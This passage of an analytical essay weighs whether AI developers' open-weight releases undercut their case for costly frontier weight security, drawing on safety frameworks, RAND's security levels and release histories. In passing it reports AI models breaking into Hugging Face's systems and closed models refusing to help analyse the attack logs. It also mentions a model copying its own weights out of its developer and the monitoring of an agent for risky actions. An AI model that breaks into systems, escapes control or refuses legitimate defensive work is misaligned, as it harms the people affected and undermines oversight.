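# Whether developers' own open-weight releases undercut their case for costly weight security

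## The objection and the terms it rests on

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT consists mostly of numbers called weights, which the developer sets by training the model on large amounts of data. Google, OpenAI and Meta publish the weights of some of their models for anyone to download. They withhold the weights of their strongest models and argue that these must be protected from thieves, including foreign governments, even if doing so is very expensive. Each practice has defenders, but it is less clear whether one company can justify both, because the people its security is meant to stop can also download the models it releases.

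In July 2026, Google and OpenAI signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter hosted by Microsoft that asked American policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. Axios noted in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) that the two had joined "despite both companies offering mostly closed models". The signatories granted that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. A security team would give the same facts as its reason for locking up the weights. The signatories also argued that closed models have the disadvantage of being open to breaches by outsiders. From a company with a closed frontier model, that sounds like a case for spending more on security.

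### Weights, and why a copy is enough

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes weights as numerical parameters that a model learns in training and that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) takes an enormous amount of hardware, energy and expert labour, and produces a set of files. Anyone who obtains these files has the model without having paid for the training, whether they downloaded them from a public page or copied them from a server they had broken into.

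Running the weight files requires computers with enough memory, software that fits the model's design, and people who can operate both. For the largest models, these requirements rule out most individuals, but not a company or a state.

Someone who has a model's weights can use it independently of the developer. When people use a model over the internet, their prompts go to the developer's servers, and the developer can keep records, refuse requests and close accounts. The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* explains that someone with the weights can run the model on their own hardware and change it as they like, with no central monitoring. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of new examples. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns that a user can alter a model's behaviour this way at minimal cost and effort, and so remove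 the safeguards that the developer trained into it. Users also sometimes weaken those safeguards by accident.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The developer may still withhold the training data and much of the code, which is why Özcan and colleagues avoid calling such models "open-source." A closed model is one whose weights stay with the developer. Outsiders may be able to use it through an app or a programming interface, but CSET also counts as closed the models that only a developer's own staff can use.

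A copy of the weights does have limits, whether it was downloaded or stolen. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander recalls that critics of OpenAI's original plan to be open, himself included, expected AI to take the form of algorithms that could leak and let anyone who had them become a frontier laboratory. Instead, he writes, people with an open-weight model can use it but cannot improve upon it. That is slightly too strong, since they can fine-tune the model, but building the next generation does take computing power and know-how that the files do not contain.

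### Publication and theft

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it chooses which model to release and when. It can test the model beforehand, and can even retrain a copy for harmful tasks to see how bad the result is. Everyone gets the weights at once, defenders as well as attackers. In a theft, the thief chooses the model, presumably the best one there is, and only the thief gets the weights. The developer may not find out for months, if ever. The stolen model may also never have been prepared for release, because the developer was relying on filters and monitoring that run on its own servers and do not protect a stolen copy.

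Neither an open release nor a theft of weights can be undone, because the developer cannot call back copies that strangers already hold. Özcan and colleagues speak of a missing "undo button". The newsletter writer thezvi observes in *AI #179 Part 2* that an open-weight model cannot have a kill switch. A stolen model cannot have one either, for the same reason.

Theft of a model is worse than publication in some ways but not in others, which complicates the developers' case. Theft is worse when it stays secret, because nobody prepares for a threat they have not heard of. Publication also gives defenders a model they can use. After OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial closed models. Axios reported that these refused on security grounds, so Hugging Face used open models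 that it could run itself. But publication spreads a model more widely, since any fraudster who can rent a server can use it, while a spy agency that steals a model may keep it to itself.

Publishing a model's weights makes them available to the spy agency too. A developer can attach a licence that forbids military use, but Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes despite such a clause. So a company that publishes a model has, in practice, given it to the adversary it names when asking for a security budget, which gives the objection much of its force.

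### The objection in premises

The objection runs as follows.

1. What justifies the cost of weight security is the harm that someone with copied weights could do.
2. The developer itself publishes the weights of a model that is nearly as capable as the one it guards.
3. So either the published model is too dangerous to publish, or the developer is over-protecting the guarded one.

The conclusion could support either releasing fewer weights or spending less on security. People worried about misuse will favor the first, and enthusiasts for open models the second. A company looking for savings would also find the second reading useful. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks companies' safety practices, notes that strong security is costly and thinks the companies will probably abandon their current security plans, which all of their safety policies allow them to do.

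A little arithmetic shows where the pressure falls. Let Δp be the amount by which security lowers the chance of theft, H<sub>s</sub> the harm a thief could do with the stolen model, and H<sub>o</sub> the harm the same thief could do with models that are already public. If preventing misuse is the only purpose, security at cost C pays for itself when

Δp × (H<sub>s</sub> − H<sub>o</sub>) > C.

The objection is that the bracket is close to zero. If so, the quality of the security makes no difference, because there is little for it to prevent.

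But the premises are about models that are nearly as *capable*, and the bracket is about *harm*, so the objector has to assume that a small gap in ability means a small gap in harm. Sometimes it does. A model that writes fraudulent emails nine-tenths as well as another probably brings in about nine-tenths of the money. But a weapon might take ten difficult steps to build, and a would-be attacker might be unable to do any of them unaided. He gets the weapon only if a model can help with all ten, yet a test that averaged over the steps would score a model that can help with nine at 90 percent and one that can help with all ten at 100. The objection is strong for harms like the fraud and may fail completely for harms like the weapon, so a general finding that two models are "close" is little help in judging it.

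Several writers have come close to this objection, the closest being Dave Banerjee in *Why Steal Model Weights?*. He lists several motives for stealing a frontier model, including selling it to another state, which might pay $100 million or more. But he doubts the weights would be worth that much, because if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, the frontier weights "aren't that valuable on the margin". This is the first of his three reasons, and the other two refer back to it. It corresponds to the bracketed term in the formula, with price in place of harm. However, his doubt is about resale, and he lists misuse by the thief as a separate motive.

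Özcan and colleagues describe a mismatch between companies, in which one developer can freely publish, after minimal evaluation, the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. The objection places that mismatch inside a single company, where it is harder to excuse because the same management makes both decisions with the same information. News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026) finds a "visible tension" between the OpenAI chief executive's warnings about concentrated power and his company's proprietary models. That complaint is related to the objection, but it concerns who should have access to models rather than the cost of securing them.

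### Four ways out

**The capability difference matters.** This reply is an objection to the second premise, or to the step from nearly as capable to nearly as harmful. The published model is weaker than the secured one, and the security protects that difference. Altman seems to reason similarly about regulation. According to Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a Chinese digest of an interview he gave to Politico, he wants limits and testing for frontier models only, and opposes licensing for models one or two generations behind, even though some harm will result. He accepts limited harms that people can understand, but not catastrophes. His policy works only if the increase in capability that makes catastrophe possible comes between the models he would leave alone and the ones he would restrict.

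Others care about the gap between closed and open models because it gives people time to respond to new dangers. Alexander estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open-weight model, and thinks this lead would let the leading companies warn of a danger and prepare for it. Nathan Lambert, a defender of open models, calls a delay of 6 to 18 months a "total blessing" in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. On this view, theft does harm by removing the delay, so guarding any one model is worthwhile only for about as long as the delay lasts. After that, the developer is paying to protect capabilities that anyone can download. Lambert cautions against treating the gap as fixed, and expects the best open models to fall further behind.

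**The published model is a different kind of model.** General capability is the wrong measure of this difference. A developer might train a model specifically for publication, keep hazardous material out of its training data, and test it thoroughly before release. That model could match an unpublished one at writing software but be far less capable in biology. Consistent with this argument, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI that did not sign the July letter, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The argument is weaker if a buyer of computing time can use fine-tuning to restore what the developer left out.

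**Security protects things other than misuse.** This reply denies the first premise. Amodei's main fear, ahead of criminals and terrorists, is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military superiority or repression. He adds that whether the models have open weights is irrelevant to this fear, and that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for an army. He is not discussing theft there, but a stolen frontier model would be useful to such a government, and an older published one might not help it much. A company could also have commercial reasons to guard the models it sells.

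Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, objects that Anthropic's concern is capability in the *wrong* state's hands. The firm says this may be correct as American policy "but it is not a safety argument". The objection has merit but does not refute the reply, because a developer that guards its weights for national advantage or revenue can still publish weaker models without contradicting itself. It should then give the public that reason for the expense instead of citing bioterrorism.

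**Other companies have already released equally strong open models.** One more release then adds little, and the developer can publish in good conscience. More than the other three replies, this one also works against the developer, because the same reasoning makes it pointless to guard any closed model at or below the level of the best open one. Expensive security is justified only if the guarded model is well above that level. According to Huxiu's summary, Altman says OpenAI's best unreleased model is far stronger than any Chinese company's best model. Outsiders cannot test that model, and Altman has a commercial interest in the claim.

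A developer may use more than one of these replies, as long as they are consistent with each other. For example, it cannot tell a regulator that its open model is harmless because rivals have published equally strong ones, and also tell its investors that nobody else's published models are nearly as strong as its own, unless it specifies which of its models each claim is about.

### Whether the policies are consistent, and whether they look it

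So far the question has been whether a developer could hold beliefs, reasonable on the evidence, under which it should both publish some weights and pay heavily to guard others. Most of the public argument has been about motive instead. Fortune (2026) asked whether the leading AI companies really want Chinese open models to stay available. Axios observed that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open weights. LeMagIT, a French trade magazine, pointed out in *Défense de l'IA open weight* that about a week before OpenAI signed a letter in favour of open models, its director of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had described them as ungovernable once released.

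These are fair things to report, and they bear on how far to trust a company's account of itself. They do not settle the logical question. Giving away weaker models to win over developers while selling access to the strongest is good business, and it would be good business whether or not the security argument was sound. Yoav Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, is scathing about the self-interest on all sides, yet he allows that the security reasons "are not invalid", and compares the choice to leaving a pistol on the table or locking it in a cabinet. (Artzi is a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, and says that he deliberately does not discuss Google.)

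A company would not escape suspicion by picking a side either. Anthropic did not sign the letter, and critics including the White House adviser David Sacks promptly accused it of using safety concerns to defend its business model, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

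## What developers publish and how it differs from what they protect

Anthropic publishes no Claude weights. A developer that does publish weights may release a former flagship once a newer model has replaced it, train a separate and usually smaller model for release, or release the best model it has. People often describe these developers as releasing models one generation behind their best, and Altman talked in similar terms about which models to leave unregulated. That description does not distinguish between the three practices.

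The objection's second premise was that a developer gives away a model nearly as capable as the one it guards. This is true as soon as a company publishes its best model. For a former flagship, whether the premise holds depends on how long the company waited to publish it, and for a purpose-built model, on how capable the company chose to make it.

### xAI's old flagships

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made the most explicit promise to publish former flagships. When it launched Grok 3 in February 2025, it planned to publish each preceding Grok as soon as the latest one was fully mature, and Musk expected Grok 3 to reach that point within a few months, according to the Irish Examiner's *Elon Musk claims new Grok-3 model outperforms OpenAI and Google rivals*. xAI had already released the weights of the 314-billion-parameter Grok-1 in March 2024.

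The next release came in August 2025, when xAI published Grok 2.5, which Musk called the company's "best model last year", according to Jiang's *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China*. The files, on xAI's page titled *Grok 2*, hold 269.5 billion parameters and take up about 500 gigabytes. Analytics India Magazine noted that users could already try Grok 4, so the published model was two generations behind. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reports that the licence forbids using Grok 2 to train other large models.

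Musk also promised to open Grok 3 within six months. In February 2026, near the end of that period, he answered "Yes" on X to a question about making the model open. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) treats this answer as fulfilling the pledge, but the answer did not itself make the weights available. Whether xAI later released them is unconfirmed. An encyclopedia-style entry, systems-analysis.ru's *Grok (xAI)*, mentions published weights for Grok-1 and Grok-2 as of August 2026, but it is a weak source.

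With delays this long, the objection is weak, because a thief who wants Grok 4 gains little from a 2024 model. The missed dates also matter for security budgets. A firm promise to publish a model in six months limits how much it is worth spending to keep that model secret, but a security team can infer very little from a promise whose date slips.

### Meta, which has tried all three

Until 2025 Meta let anyone download its best available models, the Llama series, under its own licence. The objection hardly applies to such a company, because its only secret weights are those of the next model in the months before release.

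Meta then turned to closed models. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) attributes the change to Meta falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta did not release the weights of its new flagship, Muse Spark, when it launched the model in April 2026.

On 10 August 2026, Meta partly returned to releasing open weights by publishing Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits commercial use. Glimmer has 30 billion parameters. It runs on a single consumer graphics card because Meta compressed the weights to about four bits each, which cut the memory they need from over 55 gigabytes to under 20.

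Glimmer is a purpose-built open model. Meta trained it mostly on the outputs of the much larger Muse Spark, by a method called logit distillation, as Business Today's *Meta unveils Muse Glimmer, a lightweight AI model* describes. Before a language model writes the next token (a word or piece of a word), it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. In ordinary training, a model learns only which token actually came next in some text. In logit distillation, a small "student" model learns to reproduce the whole set of probabilities that a large "teacher" assigns. Developers commonly do this by making the following sum as small as possible:

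Σ<sub>v</sub> p<sub>T</sub>(v) · log( p<sub>T</sub>(v) / p<sub>S</sub>(v) )

Here p<sub>T</sub>(v) and p<sub>S</sub>(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to token v. The sum is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every token. If the teacher gives 60 percent to one word and 30 percent to another, the student learns that the second word was also reasonable, which it could not have learned from the text alone. Glimmer therefore learns some of what Muse Spark learned, but has far fewer parameters to store it in.

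On the day of Glimmer's release Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which he called "our latest foundation model". Meta released them on 15 October as Muse Spark Open, whereas the outcome of Musk's promise about Grok 3 is less clear. The model has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of which are active for any one token. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as Muse Spark 1.2 in its title. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) adds that the company gave the open version extra safety training.

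Muse Spark was no longer Meta's best model when Meta released it for download. The stronger Muse Wonder models stayed closed, available to developers only through Meta's API, according to Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026). Muse Spark Open therefore counts as a former flagship, but only just, since it went from Meta's latest model to a public download in about two months.

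This is the objector's best example. Meta's spending on guarding Muse Spark 1.2 in August and September kept it secret for roughly two months, and Zuckerberg had announced beforehand that the secrecy would end. The money may still have been well spent. Meta presumably used some of that time for the extra training and testing, and a thief in August would have got a version without them. But a spy willing to wait until October would not have needed to steal the weights.

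Meta now needs weight security mainly for Muse Wonder and any later models. The company wrote in its October announcement that "we want everyone to have access to the best models". For Muse Wonder, that is true only if using a model on Meta's terms counts as access.

### Models that OpenAI and Google build for release

OpenAI published two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. They were its first open language models since GPT-2 in 2019, and neither was a retired product. The larger one has 116.8 billion parameters, according to Ruiz and Patel in *OpenAI’s open-source models available on IBM watsonx.ai*. It runs on one data-centre graphics processor, while the smaller one runs on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory.

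OpenAI gave its reasons the same day in *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), which called the choice between open and closed AI a "false choice" and argued for having both. Some governments cannot let data leave the country, so they need a model they can run themselves. OpenAI also wanted other countries to build on American models before building on anyone else's, and called AI models a form of soft power.

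OpenAI can achieve all of these aims without publishing its best model, but the model it publishes must be good enough for people to choose it over the alternatives, the strongest of which are Chinese. As those improve, an American open model has to improve too, so OpenAI does not entirely control the gap between its open and closed models. If it releases a better open model to keep up, it can restore the gap only by improving its closed models.

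Google has followed the purpose-built approach for longer with its Gemma series. Google DeepMind's *Gemma* describes them as lightweight models built from the same technology as Gemini, the closed series that Google sells. Gemma 4 came out in 2026 in four sizes, the largest with 31 billion parameters. Verdict's *Google unveils Gemma 4 open AI models for diverse hardware use* quotes two Google managers saying it came from the same "research and technology" as Gemini 3. That phrase could cover a shared design, similar training data, distillation or all of these, but it does not mean that any Gemma model is an older Gemini model that Google has renamed.

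Google has since extended the series without replacing it. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) announced a version for laptops on 3 June. CellGemma, which predicts how cells respond to drugs, followed at the start of December. It is still a Gemma 4 model, according to *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* (Razzaq, 2026). It is hard to say how far CellGemma is behind Gemini, because it is surely weaker in general but may well be better at its one task.

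The table lists each main release with the best closed model its developer had at the time. The last column shows the number of months from the closed model's launch to the publication of the weights.

| Developer | Open model and date | Parameters | Closed counterpart | Best closed model that day | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 2.5, August 2025 | 269.5 billion | The same model, in use in 2024 | Grok 4 | 8 or more |
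| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b, 5 August 2025 | 116.8 billion (5.1 billion active) | o4-mini, on reasoning tests | o3 family; GPT-5 came two days later | Under 4 |
| Google | Gemma 4 12B, 3 June 2026 | 12 billion | None named | Gemini 3 series | – |
| Meta | Muse Glimmer, 10 August 2026 | 30 billion | None; student of Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.2 | – |
| Meta | Muse Spark Open, 15 October 2026 | 816 billion (42 billion active) | Muse Spark 1.2 | Muse Wonder | About 2 |
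| Anthropic | None | – | – | – | – |

A model built for open release also falls behind its developer's newer models. By December 2026 OpenAI was selling the GPT-6 family, including Astra and Sol 6.2, according to Business Today's *OpenAI reverses course, keeps GPT 6 models on SpaceX owned Grok Build*. OpenAI's list of releases from 22 September to 4 November 2026 has several new GPT-6 models and an image generator, but no open-weight model. gpt-oss-120b is now sixteen months old. If it is still OpenAI's strongest open model, the objection applies to the company much less now than it did in August 2025.

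### How close gpt-oss-120b was

That month, the objection looked strong. OpenAI claimed that gpt-oss-120b "achieves near-parity with OpenAI o4-mini on core reasoning benchmarks". It had launched o4-mini in April and was still charging for it. In Interconnects' *gpt-oss*, Lambert gave o4-mini's price as $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, and estimated that serving the open model would cost at least ten times less. So by its own account, OpenAI gave away a model close to a current product less than four months after that product launched.

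But o4-mini was a smaller and cheaper model that OpenAI sold alongside o3, so "near-parity with OpenAI" did not mean near-parity with its best model. Two days after publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI released GPT-5, which widened the gap. Lambert suspected that OpenAI planned to use free models to make the cheap end of the market unprofitable for everyone while GPT-5 took the expensive end.

The tests also make the models look closer than they are. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b scored 90 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge; 80.1 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions; and 97.9 on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. The 2025 competition had 30 problems, so a score of 97.9 percent is only about six-tenths of a problem short of perfect. Any two models that score near the top of that test will look equal, even if one is much better at harder mathematics.

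Scores on short questions with one right answer also poorly predict how well a model does long jobs. Suppose one model gets each step of a task right 95 percent of the time and another 99 percent, a gap of four points. On a job of twenty steps where any mistake ruins the result, the first succeeds 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 36 percent of the time and the second 0.99<sup>20</sup> ≈ 82 percent. This calculation exaggerates the gap because real systems can notice and repair some mistakes. Still, much of the value of the closed models that companies now sell for long programming jobs comes from this kind of reliability.

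Reasoning tests also leave out some of a model's limits. gpt-oss handles only text, so users cannot show it a diagram. OpenAI trained it to use tools such as web search, but one of Lambert's contacts, who tried it early, found that it made up calls to tools from its training. Lambert also wanted others to rerun OpenAI's tests on public software, because the closed laboratories had come to build their evaluations around their own systems.

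Later claims by competitors don't help much. HotHardware's *Google's Gemma 4 Open Models Target On-Device AI From Phones To GPUs* repeats Google's claim that both of the larger Gemma 4 models outperform gpt-oss-120b. Combined with OpenAI's claim, this would mean that a compressed model on a gaming computer can beat o4-mini. That may be true on some tests, but each company chose its own comparison, and a conclusion that combines them is less reliable than either comparison alone. The figures for Muse Spark Open show how much the choice of test matters. It scored 76.4 on a programming test where Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, scored 85, yet Arab48 reported that it came out ahead on a test of choosing and using tools. Both results come from Meta's own table.

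Test scores can also understate what a published model will be able to do. Anyone who downloads it can connect it to better tools or train it further, whereas customers of a closed model have to use it more or less as the developer serves it. OpenAI tested the effect of further training before release by retraining a copy of its model for harmful tasks.

As applied to gpt-oss, then, the objection mistakes closeness to one of OpenAI's cheaper products for closeness to its best model.

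### What a purpose-built model leaves out

Some of what a developer leaves out of an open release is easy for users to restore, but some is hard, and size is the hardest. Fine-tuning can't turn a model with 30 billion parameters into one with 800 billion, so anyone who wants the larger model has to train it or steal it. A small open model will lack a dangerous ability for as long as that ability appears only in very large models. This protection applies to Gemma and Muse Glimmer but not to Muse Spark Open.

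Large models are also getting easier to run. Meta designed Muse Spark Open to work on two Apple desktop computers, each with up to 512 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 816 gigabytes, which fits in the two machines' combined memory. A small criminal business could easily afford two such machines, though most households could not. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* cautions that running open-weight models at scale can still take a lot of computing power and expertise.

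Tools are much easier to restore. OpenAI told customers who wanted images, built-in tools and integration with its platform to keep paying for its closed models. But a competent programmer can connect gpt-oss to a search engine or let it run code, so leaving out the tools only adds some work for a determined attacker. The release also lacks the filters that OpenAI runs on its own servers. OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that some developers would have to build extra safeguards to get the same protection, and an attacker will not build them.

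A developer can also hold back a stage of training. A language model first learns to continue text, which produces a base model, and is then trained further to follow instructions, reason and refuse harmful requests. OpenAI published only the finished gpt-oss models and withheld the base models, which disappointed researchers. xAI published only the base model of Grok-1. An attacker has no refusal training to remove from a base model, but the model also lacks the later training that would make it useful.

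Training data is harder to judge from outside, since OpenAI did not publish the data for gpt-oss. Besides safety, American developers have a legal reason to be careful about what data they use to train an open model. Lambert points out that they cannot take back a published model if they lose one of the many pending lawsuits over matters such as copyright. Zuckerberg complained in August 2026 that American laboratories face many restrictions on training data that foreign ones do not. A model trained on less data for legal reasons may be weaker, but there is no reason to expect it to be less capable of the harms that security is meant to prevent.

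### What a release gives away about closed models

Publishing weights also tells competitors something about the models a developer keeps. How much depends on how closely the two are related.

Anyone can read an open-weight model's design from its files. Both gpt-oss models are mixtures of experts, which means parts of the network consist of many smaller networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The larger gpt-oss uses about 4.4 percent of its parameters for each token, compared with 5.5 percent for DeepSeek V3, an earlier Chinese open model, and 5.1 percent for Muse Spark Open. OpenAI's release mostly confirmed that a design already in public use works well. It did not prove that o4-mini or GPT-5 has the same design, since a company worried about its secrets might deliberately build its open model from standard parts.

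Muse Spark Open requires much less guessing because it is a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. Its files show the size and design of Meta's recent flagship, including that the model selects 8 of 256 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer. If Meta developed Muse Wonder from the same design, competitors now have a good idea of where Meta started.

The gpt-oss models also gave outsiders their first look at the unedited reasoning that an OpenAI model writes before it answers. Lambert notes that the licence lets people use the models to train other reasoning models, so a competitor can generate as much of this reasoning as it likes and train on it. He thinks people might even be able to reconstruct the tools OpenAI used in training from the way the model tries to call them. But the reasoning outsiders get comes from gpt-oss, not from the stronger models OpenAI kept private.

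Released models also leak traces of their training data in subtler ways. A model reads text through a tokenizer, a fixed list of words and fragments that the developer builds by counting which strings recur in a large sample of text. An odd entry, such as the name of an obscure website, suggests that the sample contained it many times. The weights include a row of numbers for each entry, and training changes that row mainly when the entry appears, so a row that has barely changed suggests that the entry was rare in the training text. Anyone with the files can check every row, which a customer using a closed model over the internet cannot do. If a developer uses the same tokenizer for its open and closed models, some of these clues may apply to both.

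Attackers can also learn from the resemblance between open and closed models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a group of experts, notes that open models can help people find weaknesses in similar closed ones. The risk is presumably greatest when a company publishes one model and sells a stronger one from the same line, as Meta has done since October.

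## What developers say weight security is for

Developers give their most precise reasons for securing weights in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on which abilities would make a model dangerous and how they would protect it. These frameworks include the usual reason given in public debate, that a terrorist or hostile state might obtain the weights, but Google reserves its highest levels of protection for models that could speed up or automate AI research.

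### RAND's five levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) both refer to a scale of security levels that RAND, an American research organisation, published in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND defined each level by the strongest attacker it should be able to stop.

| Security level | Strongest attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
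|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | A top state agency on a priority operation | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

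The attacker's budget is a hundred times larger at level 5 than at level 4. Blockchain News reports that Anthropic cited RAND's view that level 5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community. So even a company with unlimited money could not promise today to protect its weights from the best-equipped states.

Two companies at "level 3" might also have quite different security measures. Google DeepMind adopts RAND's goals for each level but not the specific measures RAND lists, and notes that RAND did not intend those measures as a standard for compliance.

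### Which models get which protection

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It does not use RAND's scale. For each of its own thresholds, Anthropic states what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Developer | What the model can do | Weight security |
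|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Help people with few or moderate resources towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, adding severe expected harm | Level 2+ |
| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact cyberattacks, or manipulate people systematically, on the same scale of harm | Level 2+ |
| Google DeepMind | Has substantially accelerated AI progress | Level 3 |
| Google DeepMind | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Level 4, if the whole field adopts it |
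| OpenAI | High: help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon; automate major parts of cyberattacks; or assist every OpenAI researcher as well as a good mid-career engineer would | A list of controls, with no RAND level |
| OpenAI | Critical: for example, help an expert create a dangerous new pathogen, or improve itself with no human help | None specified in 2025; OpenAI would halt development until it had set a standard |
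| Anthropic | Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic's own ASL-3 protections |
| Anthropic | Stand in for the few experts who can design new chemical or biological weapons | At least ASL-3; for the industry, roughly level 4 |
| Anthropic | Replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Ambitious security research; for the industry, roughly level 4 |

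Google devised level 2+, which is RAND's level 2 plus measures against insiders and well-funded attackers outside government, such as background checks and a 24-hour response team. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter review, counts level 2+ among the improvements in the latest version but objects that the framework still relies on Google's internal judgement.

Google asks for less security around a model that could help with a biological weapon than around one that speeds up programming. Google DeepMind explains that the people the first model would help most have limited resources, and so are unlikely to match a criminal syndicate's skill at stealing it. But a more capable thief could sell the weights to those people or post them online, and Google acknowledges that a leak of such weights could be highly damaging.

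Google's reasoning also counts against publishing a model with this ability, since an open release would help the people Google considers incapable of stealing it. By this reasoning, Google should worry at least as much about whether a Gemma model has crossed this threshold as about whether someone has stolen a Gemini model that has.

Google DeepMind accepts that states might want to steal a model capable of cyberattacks. It still recommends only level 2+ for such a model, because defenders can automate their work too and society can adapt after a theft. It thinks higher security would probably not be worth the lost innovation.

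The case for levels 3 and 4 rests on what a thief could build with the stolen model. With enough computing power and a model that does the work of AI researchers, a thief could quickly develop far more dangerous models. Google thinks this could be catastrophic without an effective defence. For a model that only accelerates research, Google stops at level 3, partly because it expects the acceleration to come from combining models with a company's tools and working methods, which the weights do not contain.

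OpenAI's framework covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the High threshold, it requires controls that include encryption, strict limits on staff access, continuous monitoring and outside audits. These should protect against "external and internal adversaries", but OpenAI does not rank those adversaries, so a reader cannot tell whether it expects to stop a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service.

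OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, requires more than one person to approve access to "unreleased model weights". Because the rule covers only unreleased weights, it does not formally contradict OpenAI's open-weight releases, but it does not explain why OpenAI should release one model and guard another.

The 2025 text on the Critical threshold is out of date. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach Critical in cybersecurity, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had already reported that the company was rewriting the framework. One of the precautions OpenAI described for Astra was monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training, for risky actions. This guards against what the model might do while OpenAI is running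 it, but not against theft.

Under its first framework, from February 2025, Meta would not have released a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophe. It would have limited access to a core research team and protected the weights against theft. For a still more dangerous model, Meta promised to stop development and to prevent theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the new version, published in April 2026, as "significantly updated and more rigorous". The 2025 terms show how Meta first connected release and security, but they may no longer apply.

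### Four reasons, which open releases affect differently

Developers most often say weight security is for preventing misuse by criminals and terrorists. This reason is also the most vulnerable to the objection that developers publish some weights themselves. A developer can answer that objection here only if its published models lack the abilities that would make such misuse dangerous.

There is less in the frameworks about rival states gaining an advantage. Anthropic comes closest to addressing it, with a threshold for automated research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. The company names weapons development, energy and robotics as well as AI. This is close to Amodei's fear that an authoritarian government will build the more powerful AI. An older open model is much less useful than the newest one to a state in such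 a race.

Developers rarely cite protecting commercial property as a reason for weight security, although it may be the reason a finance department understands best. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a post about rivals who train their own models on the outputs of OpenAI's, gives half a sentence to "intellectual property concerns" and concentrates on dangerous abilities being copied without their safeguards. Both concerns can be sincere. The theft of a model worth billions harms its developer even if the thief uses it only to write marketing copy, and openly releasing a less valuable model does not reduce that loss.

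The remaining reason developers give for weight security is the risk of losing control of AI that speeds up AI research. Google fears that a thief could use a stolen model to build better ones. Google DeepMind notes that security also protects against a model copying its own weights out of the company. Releasing a model that is worse at research does not make either event much less serious, because gains from research ability compound. A thief who starts with a somewhat better model may end up much further ahead than someone who starts with the published one.

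The objection is therefore strongest against the reason for which Google recommends the least security, and much weaker against the reason behind levels 3 and 4. This helps the developers, but it justifies today's spending only if models that need those levels will arrive soon. OpenAI argues for starting early. Its High threshold for self-improvement exists largely because the security needed at Critical will take a long time to build. The online post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that reaching High in that area triggers only security controls.

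Even excellent security for model weights would leave other secrets exposed. The Indian Express article *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. It also reports that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for an AI venture. If the charge is true, he was trying to record conversations, which encrypting weights does not protect. Open-weight releases do not reveal such conversations either.

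### How much security costs

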